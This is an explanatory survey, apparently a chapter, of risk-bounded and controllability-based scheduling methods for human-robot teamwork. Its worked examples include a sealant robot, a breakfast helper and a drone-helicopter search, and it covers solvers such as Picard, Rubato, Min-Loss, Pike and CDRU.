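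In their 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues apply the method to the underwater mission, which needs 630 minutes before the plume erupts and is allowed a 5% chance of failure. The eruption time is normally distributed, with a mean of 900 minutes and a standard deviation of 150. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean leaves out about 4.6% of eruption times and gives the earlier limits of 600 to 1,200 minutes. The mission fails under these limits because the plume could erupt at 600 minutes, which is 30 minutes too soon.

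But half of that 4.6% is the chance of an eruption after minute 1,200, which does no harm. An interval from minute 630 to minute 1,400 leaves out a 3.59% chance of an earlier eruption and a 0.04% chance of a later one, about 3.6% in total. With this interval, the STNU passes as long as the vehicle reaches the site by minute 240. If the planner assigned the whole 5% to early eruptions, the lower limit would rise to minute 653 and the vehicle could arrive as late as minute 263.

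Boole's inequality is barely conservative here because only one duration is uncertain. The 2014 paper has an example with two uncertain durations. A vehicle must have a 99% probability of reaching an underwater volcano within the 120 minutes after it erupts. The eruption comes at minute 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the trip takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The main danger is a late eruption combined with a quick trip. The table shows the earliest departure for different ways of dividing the allowed 1% risk between the two durations, and the actual risk if the durations are independent.

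| Division of the permitted 1% | Earliest departure | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all four tails | Minute 59.6 | 0.01% |
| Equally between the two harmful tails | Minute 58.0 | 0.04% |
| Best division between the harmful tails | Minute 57.8 | 0.05% |
| No division: exact calculation | Minute 52.5 | 1% |

Even the best division of the risk makes the vehicle leave about 5 minutes later than necessary, because risk allocation requires a schedule that works even if the latest eruption and the quickest trip happen on the same day, which is much less likely than either alone. Any schedule that satisfies this requirement meets the chance constraint, but some schedules that meet the chance constraint are rejected.

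### Searching for the best division

Fang and colleagues' first solver, Picard, chooses the intervals and the timetable together. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that duration i is no longer than t, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be its limits. Picard minimises a cost, such as the mission's total length, subject to two conditions:

- The sum of Fᵢ(lᵢ) + 1 − Fᵢ(uᵢ) over all the uncertain durations is at most Δ.
- Every requirement holds in its worst case within the limits.

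The second condition uses the same replacements as the test for strong controllability, except that the limits are now unknowns. In the sealant plan, with S at minute 0, this condition becomes u ≤ P ≤ l + 3. The problem is a *convex program* if the distributions are bell-shaped and each interval contains the peak of its distribution. In a convex program, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so standard software can find it.

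The second solver, Rubato, alternates between two easier problems. It proposes limits that satisfy the chance constraint, then checks the resulting STNU for negative cycles. If it finds one, it adds a rule that the cycle's total must not be negative and proposes new limits. In the underwater mission, the first proposal is 600 to 1,200 minutes. This gives a cycle of 600 − 390 − 240 = −30, so Rubato adds the rule that the lower limit must be at least 630. The second proposal, 630 to 1,400 minutes, passes the check.

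Which solver is faster depends on the structure of the plan. For 100 uncertain tasks in a row with one overall deadline, Rubato needs at most two rounds, whereas Picard has to solve for 301 variables at once. But if the 100 tasks run in parallel and must all end close together, Rubato could need 4,951 rounds with an unlucky choice of cycles.

Fang and colleagues tested the solvers on random missions for 1 to 12 underwater vehicles, with permitted risks of 5% to 40%. Rubato was fast, but it stopped at the first acceptable schedule, which was typically far longer than necessary. Picard optimised the schedule but was much slower. The best compromise was to run Rubato until it found an acceptable schedule, then start minimising the length. This version solved more missions than Picard and was nearly as fast as Rubato.

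### Why safety and schedule need separate limits

These solvers produce fixed timetables, which work poorly for the sealant plan. A panel that always arrives at minute P meets the 3-minute window only if the worker takes between P − 3 and P minutes. The best arrival time is minute 10, which covers jobs of 7 to 10 minutes, one standard deviation either side of her mean. The plan still fails about 32% of the time, and in half of those failures the panel arrives while she is working. Reducing the failure rate to 5% would require a 5.9-minute window.

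The robot has a sensor and a 2-minute drive, so it can either leave by minute 10 or always wait until the sensor reports that she has finished. If it leaves by minute 10, it breaks the safety requirement on the 1% of jobs that take more than 12 minutes. Always waiting removes that danger, assuming the sensor's report is true.

Suppose the panel must also arrive within 14 minutes of S. A robot that waits arrives 2 minutes after she finishes, so it misses this deadline whenever she takes more than 12 minutes. The panel is now late in the same 1% of jobs.

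| Strategy | Panel arrives while she is working | Panel arrives too late | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arrival at minute 10 | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| Leave by minute 10 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Wait to see her finish | 0% | 1% | 1% |

A single chance constraint on the whole plan cannot distinguish between the last two strategies, although one of them sends the robot into an occupied workspace. Safety and schedule requirements therefore need separate risk limits. Fang and colleagues (2014) allow this by defining risk for any subset of the requirements. A designer might permit a 0.1% risk for the safety requirements and 5% for the schedule requirements. Each group then gets its own intervals, and a single strategy has to satisfy both groups.

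The waiting strategy meets both limits for the sealant plan, but no fixed arrival time can. To meet the 0.1% safety limit, the panel would have to arrive no earlier than minute 13.1, and it would then be too late for the sealant on 86% of jobs.

The designer must also say what period a limit covers. A risk of 1% per job means a failure about every two and a half weeks for a worker who seals 40 frames a week. To keep the chance of any failure in a week to 1% using Boole's inequality, the designer would have to limit the risk per job to 0.025%. A few dozen timings provide no reliable evidence about a probability that small.

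### Reacting as durations become known

Gao, Popowski and Boerkoel (2020), in *Dynamic Control of Probabilistic Simple Temporal Networks*, looked for strategies that react during the work and make success as likely as possible, without capping the probability of failure. In their example, a cook bakes two dishes one after the other. The first takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the second takes 27.5, with a standard deviation of 3. Each must come out within 5 minutes of being done, and dinner must be ready 50 to 55 minutes after the start.

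Their better method, Min-Loss, first cuts a small probability from each tail, here 2.5%, and tests whether the resulting plan is dynamically controllable. If the plan fails the test, Min-Loss narrows the intervals involved in the conflict, but only on the side that causes it. For the dinner, the final intervals are 16.1 to 22.6 minutes for the first dish and 25.9 to 32.3 minutes for the second. By Boole's inequality, these intervals guarantee success at least 53% of the time. The expected success rate is higher, 74%, because many outcomes outside the intervals also work.

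A fixed timetable did slightly better, at 75%, and a method that recalculated its timetable once the first dish was done reached 89%. Min-Loss did worse because its executive starts each action as early as allowed. If the first dish is done by then, the best time to put in the second is minute 22.5. Dinner is then on time if the second dish takes 22.5 to 32.5 minutes, which happens about 90% of the time.

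Reacting helped more on larger problems. Gao and colleagues simulated each plan 200 times on two sets of test problems, leaving out any problem that no method ever completed.

| Method | 455 multi-agent problems | 155 car-sharing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Loss | 46% | 57% |
| Timetable recalculated after each event | 32% | 55% |
| Fixed timetable | 22% | 52% |

On the car-sharing problems, the differences in this table were not statistically significant. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because tasks there mostly fail by running late. In the multi-agent set, as in the sealant plan, more tasks can fail by being either early or late, so it helps to know when the previous task ended. But even Min-Loss failed on more than half of the multi-agent runs, so the strategy with the highest available success rate may still be far too risky to use.

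Other work combines reacting with a cap on risk. In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, Wang found that reacting allowed scheduling of problems at least ten times larger than fixed timetables could handle under a chance constraint. Moving risk between durations in response to conflicts solved a further 10% of the test scenarios, compared with dividing it equally. In *Dynamic Execution of Temporal Plans with Sensing Actions and Bounded Risk*, Santana demonstrated chance-constrained planning on human–robot manufacturing, with plans that branch on what the robot observes.

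In *Robust Execution of Probabilistic STNs*, Hunsberger and Posenato (2024) use an executive that can react to a duration outside its interval and continue the attempt.

### Measuring how far a plan falls short

An ordinary controllability test doesn't distinguish a plan that fails once in a thousand jobs from one that fails every time. In *Quantifying Controllability in Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, Akmal, Ammons and colleagues (2020) replaced the yes-or-no result with a number between 0 and 1, the *degree of strong controllability*. This is the largest share of the possible outcomes that one fixed timetable can cover, counting only sets of outcomes formed by choosing one interval for each duration. In the sealant plan, a fixed timetable covers 3 of the 7 minutes between her fastest and slowest times, so the degree is 3/7, or about 43%.

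This treats every time from 5 to 12 minutes as equally likely. For a pSTN, Akmal and colleagues measure probability instead of minutes, which raises the sealant plan's figure to 68% because her times cluster near the middle of that range.

The *degree of dynamic controllability* is the equivalent for strategies that react. Estimating it with a separate interval for each task can seriously understate it. Suppose two tasks each take 0 to 2 hours and must together take no more than 3. If the second starts as soon as the first ends, the plan succeeds in 87.5% of outcomes. The best pair of intervals allows each task 1.5 hours and covers only 56.25% of outcomes, because it excludes cases in which a short task makes up for a long one.

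Akmal and colleagues therefore estimate the dynamic figure from the distribution of the total time. In simulations, the correlation between their estimates and actual success rates was 0.999 for fixed timetables and about 0.95 for reacting strategies. A designer could use these figures to compare two layouts or decide whether a sensor is worth buying. They are less suitable as safety limits, because the estimate for reacting strategies assumes that the durations are independent, and a single number again combines safety failures with late panels.

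### Times with a long tail

Most of these tests used normal or uniform distributions, but human times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow jobs. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Control of PSTNs with Skewed Distributions*, Chen, Ma and colleagues cite an online human–robot packing game in which a heavy-tailed distribution such as the lognormal fitted people's times best. (A time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution.) They rebuilt the two sets of test problems with five distributions and measured success rates again. The table gives the results for Min-Loss.

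| Distribution | Longer tail | Multi-agent | Car-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Neither | 28% | 49% |
| Gamma | Slow jobs | 36% | 65% |
| Exponential | Slow jobs | 30% | 61% |
| Lognormal | Slow jobs | 31% | 42% |
| Beta | Fast jobs | 12% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally work better when the long tail is on the slow side. The evidence for human timing is mixed, because the lognormal distribution did worse than the normal on the car-sharing problems. The rebuilt distributions also differ in their averages and spread, so shape alone may not explain the results.

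Adapting the methods to skewed distributions changed success rates by no more than 4 percentage points. In a closer study of one car-sharing problem, planning with the correct skewed distribution worked about as well as planning with a normal one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simple rule of doing the next permitted action as early as possible may be enough for work with people. For the sealant robot, that rule is sensible only if the plan forbids the robot to leave before she finishes.

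### When the probabilities are wrong

A poor choice of distribution may hardly affect the success rate but still invalidate a risk limit. Suppose the worker's times are lognormal rather than normal, with the same mean of 8.5 minutes and the same standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that she takes more than 12 minutes is then 2.0% instead of 1.0%, and the chance that she takes more than 13.1 minutes is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. A stricter limit depends more on the far end of the tail, where there are the fewest timings to check the distribution against.

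Rare long delays have a larger effect. Suppose a blocked nozzle adds 10 minutes to 1 job in 50. She then exceeds 12 minutes on about 3% of jobs, three times what the normal distribution predicts. A sample of 30 timings will more likely than not include no blocked nozzle. Boole's inequality still holds in both cases, but the planner has added up the wrong probabilities, so the real risk can exceed their sum.

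Task durations may rise together, for example when a tired worker is slow on every task. Boole's inequality holds however closely the durations are related, so a guarantee based on it remains valid if each duration's distribution is right. Assuming independence to get a less cautious figure can make the guarantee fail.

Suppose the worker seals two frames in a row and has 22 minutes for both. The table shows the chance of an overrun for different correlations between the two times, where 0 means the times are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together.

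| Correlation | Chance of taking more than 22 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| Limit from Boole's inequality, 11 minutes each | 9.6% |

If the permitted risk is 1%, a planner who assumes independence would approve this plan, although the real risk could be several times higher. A planner who uses risk allocation would reject it and require 24.7 minutes, which is enough whatever the correlation.

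With a fixed timetable, a positive correlation between durations can make success more likely, because overruns tend to occur in the same runs, leaving more runs with none. *A Column Generation Approach to Correlated Simple Temporal Networks* (Murray, Arulselvan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that flies two legs and must start the second at a fixed time. If the legs are independent, the best starting time succeeds in 30% of runs. The same starting time succeeds in 39% of runs when the correlation is 0.9 and in 16% when it is −0.9. Boole's inequality gives a lower bound of about 15% for this timetable, which holds in all three cases.

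Murray and colleagues developed a method that includes the correlations directly and tested it on thousands of simulated drone deliveries. On problems where even the best schedule succeeded less than half the time, their schedules were on average 8.5% more likely to succeed than those based on Boole's inequality. Assuming independence sometimes led to a predicted success rate three times the real one. Their method took up to 400 seconds when four durations were correlated, whereas the one based on Boole's inequality always finished within a second. It also needs reliable estimates of the correlations, which are harder to get than timings of single tasks. An earlier method from Murray, Cashmore and colleagues, which also dropped both Boole's inequality and the assumption of independence, cut the cost of schedules about tenfold on average.

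Boole's inequality is conservative, but this seems acceptable for safety requirements because it removes one assumption about the person. The risk can still vary during a shift. If her mean time rises to 10 minutes when she is tired, she exceeds 12 minutes on about 9% of those jobs, even if the figure for the whole shift is much lower.

### Recent methods

Newer research extends chance constraints to other kinds of uncertainty. In *Planning and Scheduling Business Processes under Control-Flow Uncertainty*, Kunkler and Rinderle-Ma (2026) consider jobs in which the activities needed depend on what happens during the work. A frame that might need a second coat of sealant would be a similar case. One version of their method first chooses which activities to plan for, keeping unnecessary ones to a minimum, and then schedules them. The other chooses and schedules activities at the same time.

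*A Decision Diagram Approach for the Parallel Machine Scheduling Problem* (2025) places a chance constraint on each machine's whole sequence of jobs and accepts any distribution with finitely many values. Such a method could use recorded times directly, without fitting a curve to them, but the plan would not account for delays absent from the records.

Some methods for uncertain durations do not limit risk. *Learning to Solve Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling Problems with Duration Uncertainty* (2025) trains a scheduler to minimise the expected completion time, using each task's shortest, longest and most likely duration. A schedule with a low expected completion time can still occasionally break a safety requirement, so such a scheduler would need a separate check.

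*Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* uses firm limits instead of chance constraints because its industrial partners considered even a small permitted probability of a miss unacceptable. Firm limits are reasonable for a machine whose times are bounded. A person can still overrun limits taken from past timings, and the plan then no longer includes the probability of an overrun.

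## Planning when the person also chooses what to do

So far the plan has fixed which actions happen, and the worker has varied only how long hers take. People also vary what they do and in what order. The worker may seal the right side of the frame before the left, or see a gap in the first coat and apply a second. The robot also has choices, such as which side to approach from, and some combinations of its choices and hers will fail.

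### Writing choices into the plan

A *temporal plan network with uncertainty*, or TPNU, adds choices to an STNU. Karpas, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Execution of Plans for Human-Robot Teams*, define it using these elements:

- A *choice* has a fixed list of options, such as "left side first" and "right side first".
- Each choice belongs to someone. The robot makes the *controllable* choices, and the person or nature makes the *uncontrollable* ones.
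- Each time point and requirement has a *guard*, which is the set of choices under which it applies. "Robot arrives from the left" happens only if the robot chooses to approach from the left.

Once everyone has chosen, the planner drops whatever has a false guard, and an ordinary STNU remains.

### How Pike infers and adapts

Pike is an executive for TPNUs. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) illustrates it with a robot that helps Alice make breakfast. Alice takes a mug or a glass, the robot fetches coffee grounds or juice, and Alice then makes coffee or pours juice. She also has either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. She is late for work, so everything must be ready within 7 minutes.

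Pike does most of its reasoning before work starts:

1. It calculates the time limits between events with the shortest-route method for ordinary networks, but labels each limit with the choices under which it holds. Coffee and a bagel together take more than 7 minutes, so Pike rules out that pair.
2. It links each action to the earlier actions that supply what it needs. Pouring coffee needs a mug, which Alice has only if she took one. If some other action could undo a condition before it is needed, Pike adds a rule to prevent that.
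3. It turns these *causal links* and the timing conflicts into logical rules about choices, then compiles the rules into a compact record of every combination that can succeed.

During the work, Pike repeats three further steps:

1. When sensors report one of Alice's choices, it removes every option that no longer fits a successful combination.
2. It starts a robot action only if at least one successful combination would remain afterwards.
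3. It checks that the conditions behind the causal links still hold, and reports failure as soon as no successful combination is left.

If Alice picks up the mug, she has no glass for juice, so Pike infers that she will make coffee and sends the robot for the grounds. Coffee leaves no time for a bagel, so Pike also infers that she will have cereal, and the robot fetches milk. If she picks up the glass instead, she can still have either a bagel or cereal. But if the toaster oven then breaks, only cereal is possible, and the robot fetches milk.

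Pike infers by elimination and does not estimate how likely each option is. If several options remain, it may take any robot action that leaves at least one successful combination open, even if that action removes the option Alice would have preferred.

### Tests of Pike

Levine and Williams ran Pike in two physical demonstrations. One was the breakfast, with a robot arm and a camera system that tracked tags on the objects. In the other, a person and several robots assembled part of an aircraft wing. One robot fetched a temporary fastener if the person picked up pliers, and the pliers if the person picked up the fastener. The robots responded with little noticeable delay. The demonstrations show that Pike can run on real hardware, but they do not measure how often it succeeds.

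The larger tests simulated 2,000 generated plans in which a person repeatedly chose one of two or three actions and the robot then had to choose the matching one. Levine and Williams compared Pike with a method based on Kirk, an earlier planner. That method guessed all the person's choices before starting and replanned whenever a guess proved wrong. Pike never had to replan, and it finished 13.4% faster on average. Most of the gain came from avoiding the time needed to undo a wrong action, for example by putting down the coffee grounds. Without that delay, Pike was 2.2% faster.

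The plans suited Pike because the person always chose first and each choice left the robot only one correct response. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by guessing too early. It does not test whether Pike predicts real people well, and Levine and Williams list a user study as future work.

They also generated 500 more complicated plans to test how Pike performs on larger problems. Preparation exceeded a 30-minute limit for 24.8% of them. Only 94 of the 500 could succeed, and Pike prepared and ran 75 of those. The longest delay in Pike's decision loop was half a second or less in 85.3% of these runs and longer in the other 11. These delays count as part of the robot's thinking time. A half-second delay would hardly matter in the sealant plan, where the robot has a minute to spare.

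Checking whether a TPNU has any successful execution is *NP-complete*, so no known method is quick for every plan, and preparation generally takes longer as the number of combinations grows. Levine and Williams therefore advise designers to include the most likely failures and human choices, and to leave out remote possibilities.

### The helicopter and the drone

The version of Pike in these tests does not protect a plan against contingent durations. Karpas and colleagues added that protection and illustrated it with a search for a missing vehicle. A drone must search location A, a piloted helicopter must search location C, and they must search location B together. The flight from base to B takes 2 to 4 minutes, and every other flight takes 3 to 4. The pilot will wait at most 2 minutes for the drone at B. The pilot chooses whether to visit B or C first, and Pike chooses whether the drone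 visits A or B first.

The example ignores the time spent searching A and C. If both aircraft leave at minute 0, the four combinations work out as follows:

| Pilot's first stop | Drone's first stop | Pilot reaches B | Drone reaches B | Pilot's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Minute 2 to 4 | Minute 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 minutes |
| B | A | Minute 2 to 4 | Minute 6 to 8 | 2 to 6 minutes |
| C | A | Minute 6 to 8 | Minute 6 to 8 | 0 to 2 minutes |
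| C | B | Minute 6 to 8 | Minute 2 to 4 | None |

Only the second combination can break the pilot's limit. Pike finds this before take-off by applying the worst-case replacements from the test for strong controllability. The drone must reach B no more than 2 minutes after the pilot. In the worst case, the pilot arrives after 2 minutes and the drone's flight from A takes 4, so the drone must leave A no later than 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 minutes after the pilot takes off. But the drone may need 4 minutes to reach A, so the two limits form a cycle that totals −4.

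In a TPNU, each derived limit also keeps the guards of the limits it was derived from. The guards on this cycle are "pilot goes to B first" and "drone goes to A first", so Pike records that pair as a conflict. If Pike detects that the pilot is heading for B, it sends the drone to B. If the pilot heads for C, the drone can go to A or B.

The test requires one fixed timetable for each combination of choices, so the original sealant plan would still fail. If a flight exceeds its limits, this version of Pike can also ask the pilot to relax a requirement.

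### Acting on a likely intention

Elimination does not help the robot decide when several intentions are still possible. Levine's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation*, adds a probability for each intention. The executive updates these probabilities as the person acts, estimates the risk that the plan will fail, and looks for robot actions that are safe enough. It can ask a question to reduce uncertainty, and it warns the team when failure becomes likely. An extension saves computing time by ignoring extremely unlikely scenarios.

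Suppose past missions suggest a 95% chance that this pilot will go to C first. Sending the drone to A before the pilot has chosen then carries a risk of about 5%. A risk limit of 10% permits this. Under a limit of 1%, the executive would have to ask the pilot or send the drone to B, which works with either choice. The executive should also count the total probability of any unlikely scenarios it ignores against the limit.

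*Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes how the limit affects RIKER, the thesis's executive, and treats helpfulness as something to measure and trade against risk. With a low limit, the robot often does nothing until it is sure that it can help, but with a higher one it acts sooner, before the person's intention is certain. Levine's experiments in a test domain called spelling Blocksworld showed this trade-off, and so did the 2020 paper's experiments.

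Doing nothing can also be risky. A sealant robot that waits more than a minute after the worker finishes will bring the panel too late. The probabilities also depend on what the robot does, since a pilot who sees the drone leave for A has a reason to go to C.

### When the person does not choose as predicted

Pike's predictions depend on people being rational and not knowingly making choices that conflict with the plan. Karpas and colleagues similarly assume a friendly teammate who will not make the task fail. To avoid causing a failure, even a well-meaning pilot has to know where the drone has gone, how long its flights take and which choices Pike has ruled out. Alice may misjudge how long a bagel takes, or decide that she would rather be late than eat cereal.

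The assumption is weakest for choices that depend on facts rather than preferences. Suppose the sealant plan has a deadline that leaves no time for a second coat. An executive that follows Pike's rule would exclude the second coat and proceed as if one coat were always enough. But the worker applies a second coat when the first has a gap, which can happen whatever the deadline. The executive will detect that the plan has failed when she starts the second coat, but the robot may already be on its way.

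People also do things that the plan does not list. Pike detects such a departure and reports failure, but it cannot adapt. *Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams* (Levine and Williams, 2014) describes this as Pike's one major limitation. Every option a designer leaves out to save preparation time makes such failures more likely.

The system can also infer the wrong choice from sensor data. In the kitchen tests, it inferred that Alice had chosen the mug whenever the mug moved and the robot had not moved it, but Alice might have been pushing it aside to reach a glass.

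### Plans that work for every choice

The alternative is to treat the person's choices as adversarial, which means that the plan must succeed whichever of the listed options the person chooses, not that the person is hostile. Durations are treated the same way in an STNU.

In the search, a drone that goes to B first is sure to satisfy the pilot's limit, whatever the pilot chooses. However, this makes the search longer if the pilot goes to C first. The two aircraft then meet at B between minutes 6 and 8 whether the drone starts with A or B, but a drone that started with B must still fly to A, which takes another 3 to 4 minutes.

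If the drone waits to see where the pilot goes, it could break the limit. When the pilot heads for B and arrives after 2 minutes, a drone that needs 4 minutes must have left when the pilot did to stay within the limit. Asking the pilot before take-off solves the problem, provided the pilot keeps to the answer.

*Conditional simple temporal networks* express this reading formally. Some of their time points are *observations*, each of which reveals whether a particular statement is true, such as "the first coat has a gap". The other time points and the requirements have labels that, much like guards, specify the conditions under which they apply. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi, 2012) combines these networks with contingent durations, partly to model medical treatment. A combined network is dynamically controllable if one strategy,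 based only on what has already been observed, meets every applicable requirement for all durations and all branches.

### Why every branch is harder to check

Checking an STNU for dynamic controllability takes polynomial time. With branches, the problem is *PSPACE-complete* even without contingent durations, as Cairo and Rizzi (2016) proved in *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" again means at least as hard as any other problem in the class. PSPACE includes every problem in NP, and most researchers believe it also includes harder ones.

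The difference comes from what each test checks. Pike looks for one combination of choices that works, and it assumes the person's choices can be the ones the plan needs. An adversarial test checks whether the robot has a first move that leaves it a workable response to every choice the person might make, and so on to the end of the plan, much like checking whether the first player in a game can always win.

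Cairo and Rizzi's proof uses such a game. Two players take turns setting variables to true or false. The first player wins if every *clause*, a group of three terms, contains at least one true term. To see how a network can represent this, suppose for now that the planner sets the first player's variables and nature sets the second player's. The network ends with two tasks, A and B:

- A must always come at least 1 minute after B.
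- For each clause, B must come at least 1 minute after A if all three terms are false.

If even one clause is false, both rules apply, and no timetable can satisfy both. The planner therefore has a successful strategy exactly when the first player can always win.

In a conditional network, nature sets every variable. Cairo and Rizzi therefore let the planner signal its choice of value by taking one of two actions. If nature picks the other value, the rest of the network becomes easy to schedule, so nature can win only by picking the signalled one. This construction turns any such game into a network, so checking networks is at least as hard as deciding these games. Cairo and Rizzi also give an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

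Adding contingent durations cannot make the general problem easier, because every conditional network is also a combined network with no contingent durations. Small plans are still practical to check, but each independent yes-or-no observation doubles the number of scenarios.

### Which reading to use

Under Pike's reading, the plan succeeds if the person keeps choosing options that Pike has left open. This assumption is reasonable when the person can see which options remain and a surprise only causes a delay, as in the breakfast example. The adversarial reading guarantees success for every listed choice. It suits requirements that keep the robot away from people, and choices that depend on facts, such as whether there is a gap in the sealant.

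A designer can combine safety guarantees and predictions in one plan. The executive would follow a strategy that meets the safety requirements on every branch, and use predictions only to choose among the actions this strategy allows. The sealant robot could fetch the panel early because the worker will probably need only one coat, but wait outside her workspace until she confirms she has finished.

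### Predictions with a statistical guarantee

Newer methods use learned models to predict intentions, and these models can be confidently wrong. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, limit the resulting errors by having the robot ask for help. In one task, a person shows the robot how to sort objects into bins for vegetables, children's toys and miscellaneous orange items. A carrot could belong in two of the bins. The robot handles each object as follows:

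1. A model gives each possible intention a confidence score, and the robot keeps those above a threshold.
2. For each intention it has kept, the robot finds the best action.
3. If they all lead to the same action, the robot takes it. If they lead to different actions, the robot asks the person.

The robot therefore asks only about differences that would affect what it does. A lower threshold keeps more intentions, so errors are rarer but questions are more frequent.

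Lidard and colleagues use 500 recorded scenarios to choose the threshold and the model's other settings. For each combination of settings, they test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the permitted level, and they use only combinations for which they can reject it. Suppose the limit is 5% and one combination leads to a wrong action in 15 of the 500 scenarios. If its true error rate were 5%, 15 or fewer errors would occur only about 2% of the time, so the designer can be fairly confident that the combination meets the limit. Testing many combinations requires stronger evidence for each, since one may do well by luck.

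In simulations and on real robots, the method needed 5 to 30% less human help than the alternatives. Its guarantee holds on average over new scenarios of the same kind as the recorded ones, so it may not hold for a new worker or a changed layout. It also assumes that the person cooperates and reveals their true intention when asked. The method permits a small share of errors, unlike a proof of controllability, but it does not need a model of how people ought to choose.

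*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also studies when a robot should ask questions. It compares asking selectively with asking nothing and with asking about every uncertainty. A separate simulation, with 24 runs per method, tests how well a robot recognises intentions during the work. Some runs include ambiguous behaviour, which a test limited to rational choices would miss, but only two people took part.

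Asking the worker a question also takes time. If the sealant robot waits until she has finished before asking whether she wants a second coat, she has to answer before the robot's one minute to leave runs out. It is better to ask while she is still sealing, and to ask again only if she does something that conflicts with her answer.

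## Staying safe when a person exceeds the planned limits

Every guarantee so far lapses when human times break the assumptions behind it. If the worker is still applying sealant at minute 13 of a job with a 12-minute limit, the robot needs a procedure for the rest of the job:

1. Detect that a duration has left its limits.
2. Hold the robot in a state that is safe for as long as needed.
3. Recheck the rest of the plan, using the times so far and new limits for the unfinished work.
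4. If the plan fails the check, relax a requirement or make a new plan.
5. Resume once the plan passes and nobody is in the way.

This procedure rescues the plan, while separate safety equipment protects the worker from contact.

### Detecting the overrun and holding the robot

The executive can detect from the clock that a job has run long. If the report that she has finished can take up to 30 seconds to arrive, a report missing at minute 12 may only be delayed, so the executive can't confirm an overrun until minute 12.5. It doesn't need that confirmation, because the robot should stay where it is whether the job or only the report is late.

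A person can also finish a job sooner than the planned limits allow. Suppose the robot has other work until minute 5 because the limits rule out an earlier finish. If the worker finishes at minute 3, the panel arrives at minute 7, a minute too late for the sealant. She is in no danger, provided the report that she has finished is true.

A holding state is safe only if the robot can stay in it for as long as necessary. A robot parked outside the person's workspace can do this, but a hovering drone can wait only until its battery runs low. The executive must also cancel any pending instruction to leave, such as one to leave by minute 10. The robot's motors can stay on during the wait under *monitored standstill*, a safety function that checks that the robot is still and stops it if it moves.

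### Rechecking the plan

Suppose again that the panel arrives 2 minutes after the person finishes her task, the robot needs 4 minutes to fasten it, and the frame must leave the station by minute 18. If she takes 12 minutes, the frame is ready exactly on time. But at minute 12 she is still working and says she needs another 2 or 3 minutes. The executive replaces her original range with 14 to 15 minutes and repeats the test. In the worst case, the frame is ready at minute 21 (15 + 2 + 4), which is 3 minutes late.

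The new range is less reliable than the old one. If the 12-minute limit was the longest of 19 timings, there is no data on how long jobs last when they run past 12 minutes, and her own estimate may be optimistic. The robot should therefore still wait for her to report that she has finished.

### Relaxing a requirement

A failed plan is harder to repair once work has started, because the times of some events are already fixed and people are waiting for an answer. Karpas and colleagues extended Pike, a program that executes plans, so that it can negotiate changes with people during the work. Pike uses *conflict-directed relaxation with uncertainty* (CDRU), an algorithm previously used to help people revise plans in advance.

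The designer first lists which requirements CDRU may loosen and which contingent ranges it may narrow. Each change has a cost, and each option in the plan has a value. When a plan fails, Pike records the choices already made and the durations already known. CDRU then repeats three steps:

1. It finds a set of requirements and durations that cannot all hold together.
2. It calculates the least costly changes that resolve every conflict found so far.
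3. It proposes the result to the person. If she refuses, she can add a requirement, such as "no more than 3 minutes", which CDRU treats as a further conflict.

The search ends when she accepts a workable plan or no candidates remain.

Karpas and colleagues illustrate this with their example of a search for a missing vehicle, where the helicopter pilot will wait at most 2 minutes for the drone at location B. The pilot flies to C first, arrives after 3 minutes and sets off for B. That flight takes 3 to 4 minutes, so she will reach B between minutes 6 and 7. Pike has sent the drone to A, but an unexpected storm stretches that flight to 6 minutes, 2 more than its limit. The drone's next flight should also take 3 to 4 minutes, so it will reach B between minutes 9 and 10.

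In the worst case, the pilot arrives at minute 6 and the drone at minute 10. Pike therefore asks her whether she will wait up to 4 minutes instead of 2. If she agrees, the search continues. If she will wait only 3 minutes, the plan works only if the drone's last flight is guaranteed to take no more than 3 minutes.

The revised plan assumes that the drone's second flight will take no more than 4 minutes, although the storm has just made the first take 6. If the second also takes 6, the pilot could wait 6 minutes, a problem the example does not address. After an overrun, the executive should check whether the same cause affects later actions, and widen their limits before proposing a revised plan. Karpas and colleagues offer the storm as an illustration and do not report trials with pilots, so it is unclear how well people negotiate while flying or working.

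### What must not be negotiable

In the sealant plan, CDRU could make up the missing 3 minutes by letting the frame leave at minute 21 or by letting the robot leave at minute 12, 3 minutes before the worker finishes. In the second case, the robot would arrive at minute 14, while she may still be sealing. Both changes are 3 minutes long, and CDRU can distinguish them only by using the designer's list of permitted changes.

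That list must therefore exclude the rule that the robot waits for her to finish. Giving the rule a very high penalty is not enough, because the algorithm could still select it when every alternative has a higher penalty or none exists. Her consent is not enough either, because a worker who is already late and holding up the next station is under pressure to say yes.

The same applies to separation distances and to limits on speed and force. These belong in the safety controller, where the executive cannot change them. Physical facts are also not negotiable, but this is because an agreement cannot change them. If the sealant sets after 3 minutes, it will still do so when there is an agreement to use it after 5.

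Other requirements can be negotiated, but only with the people they affect. The pilot can extend her own wait if she has the fuel, but the sealant worker cannot agree to a later departure for the crew at the next station. Narrowing a contingent range also requires the agreement of the person doing the work.

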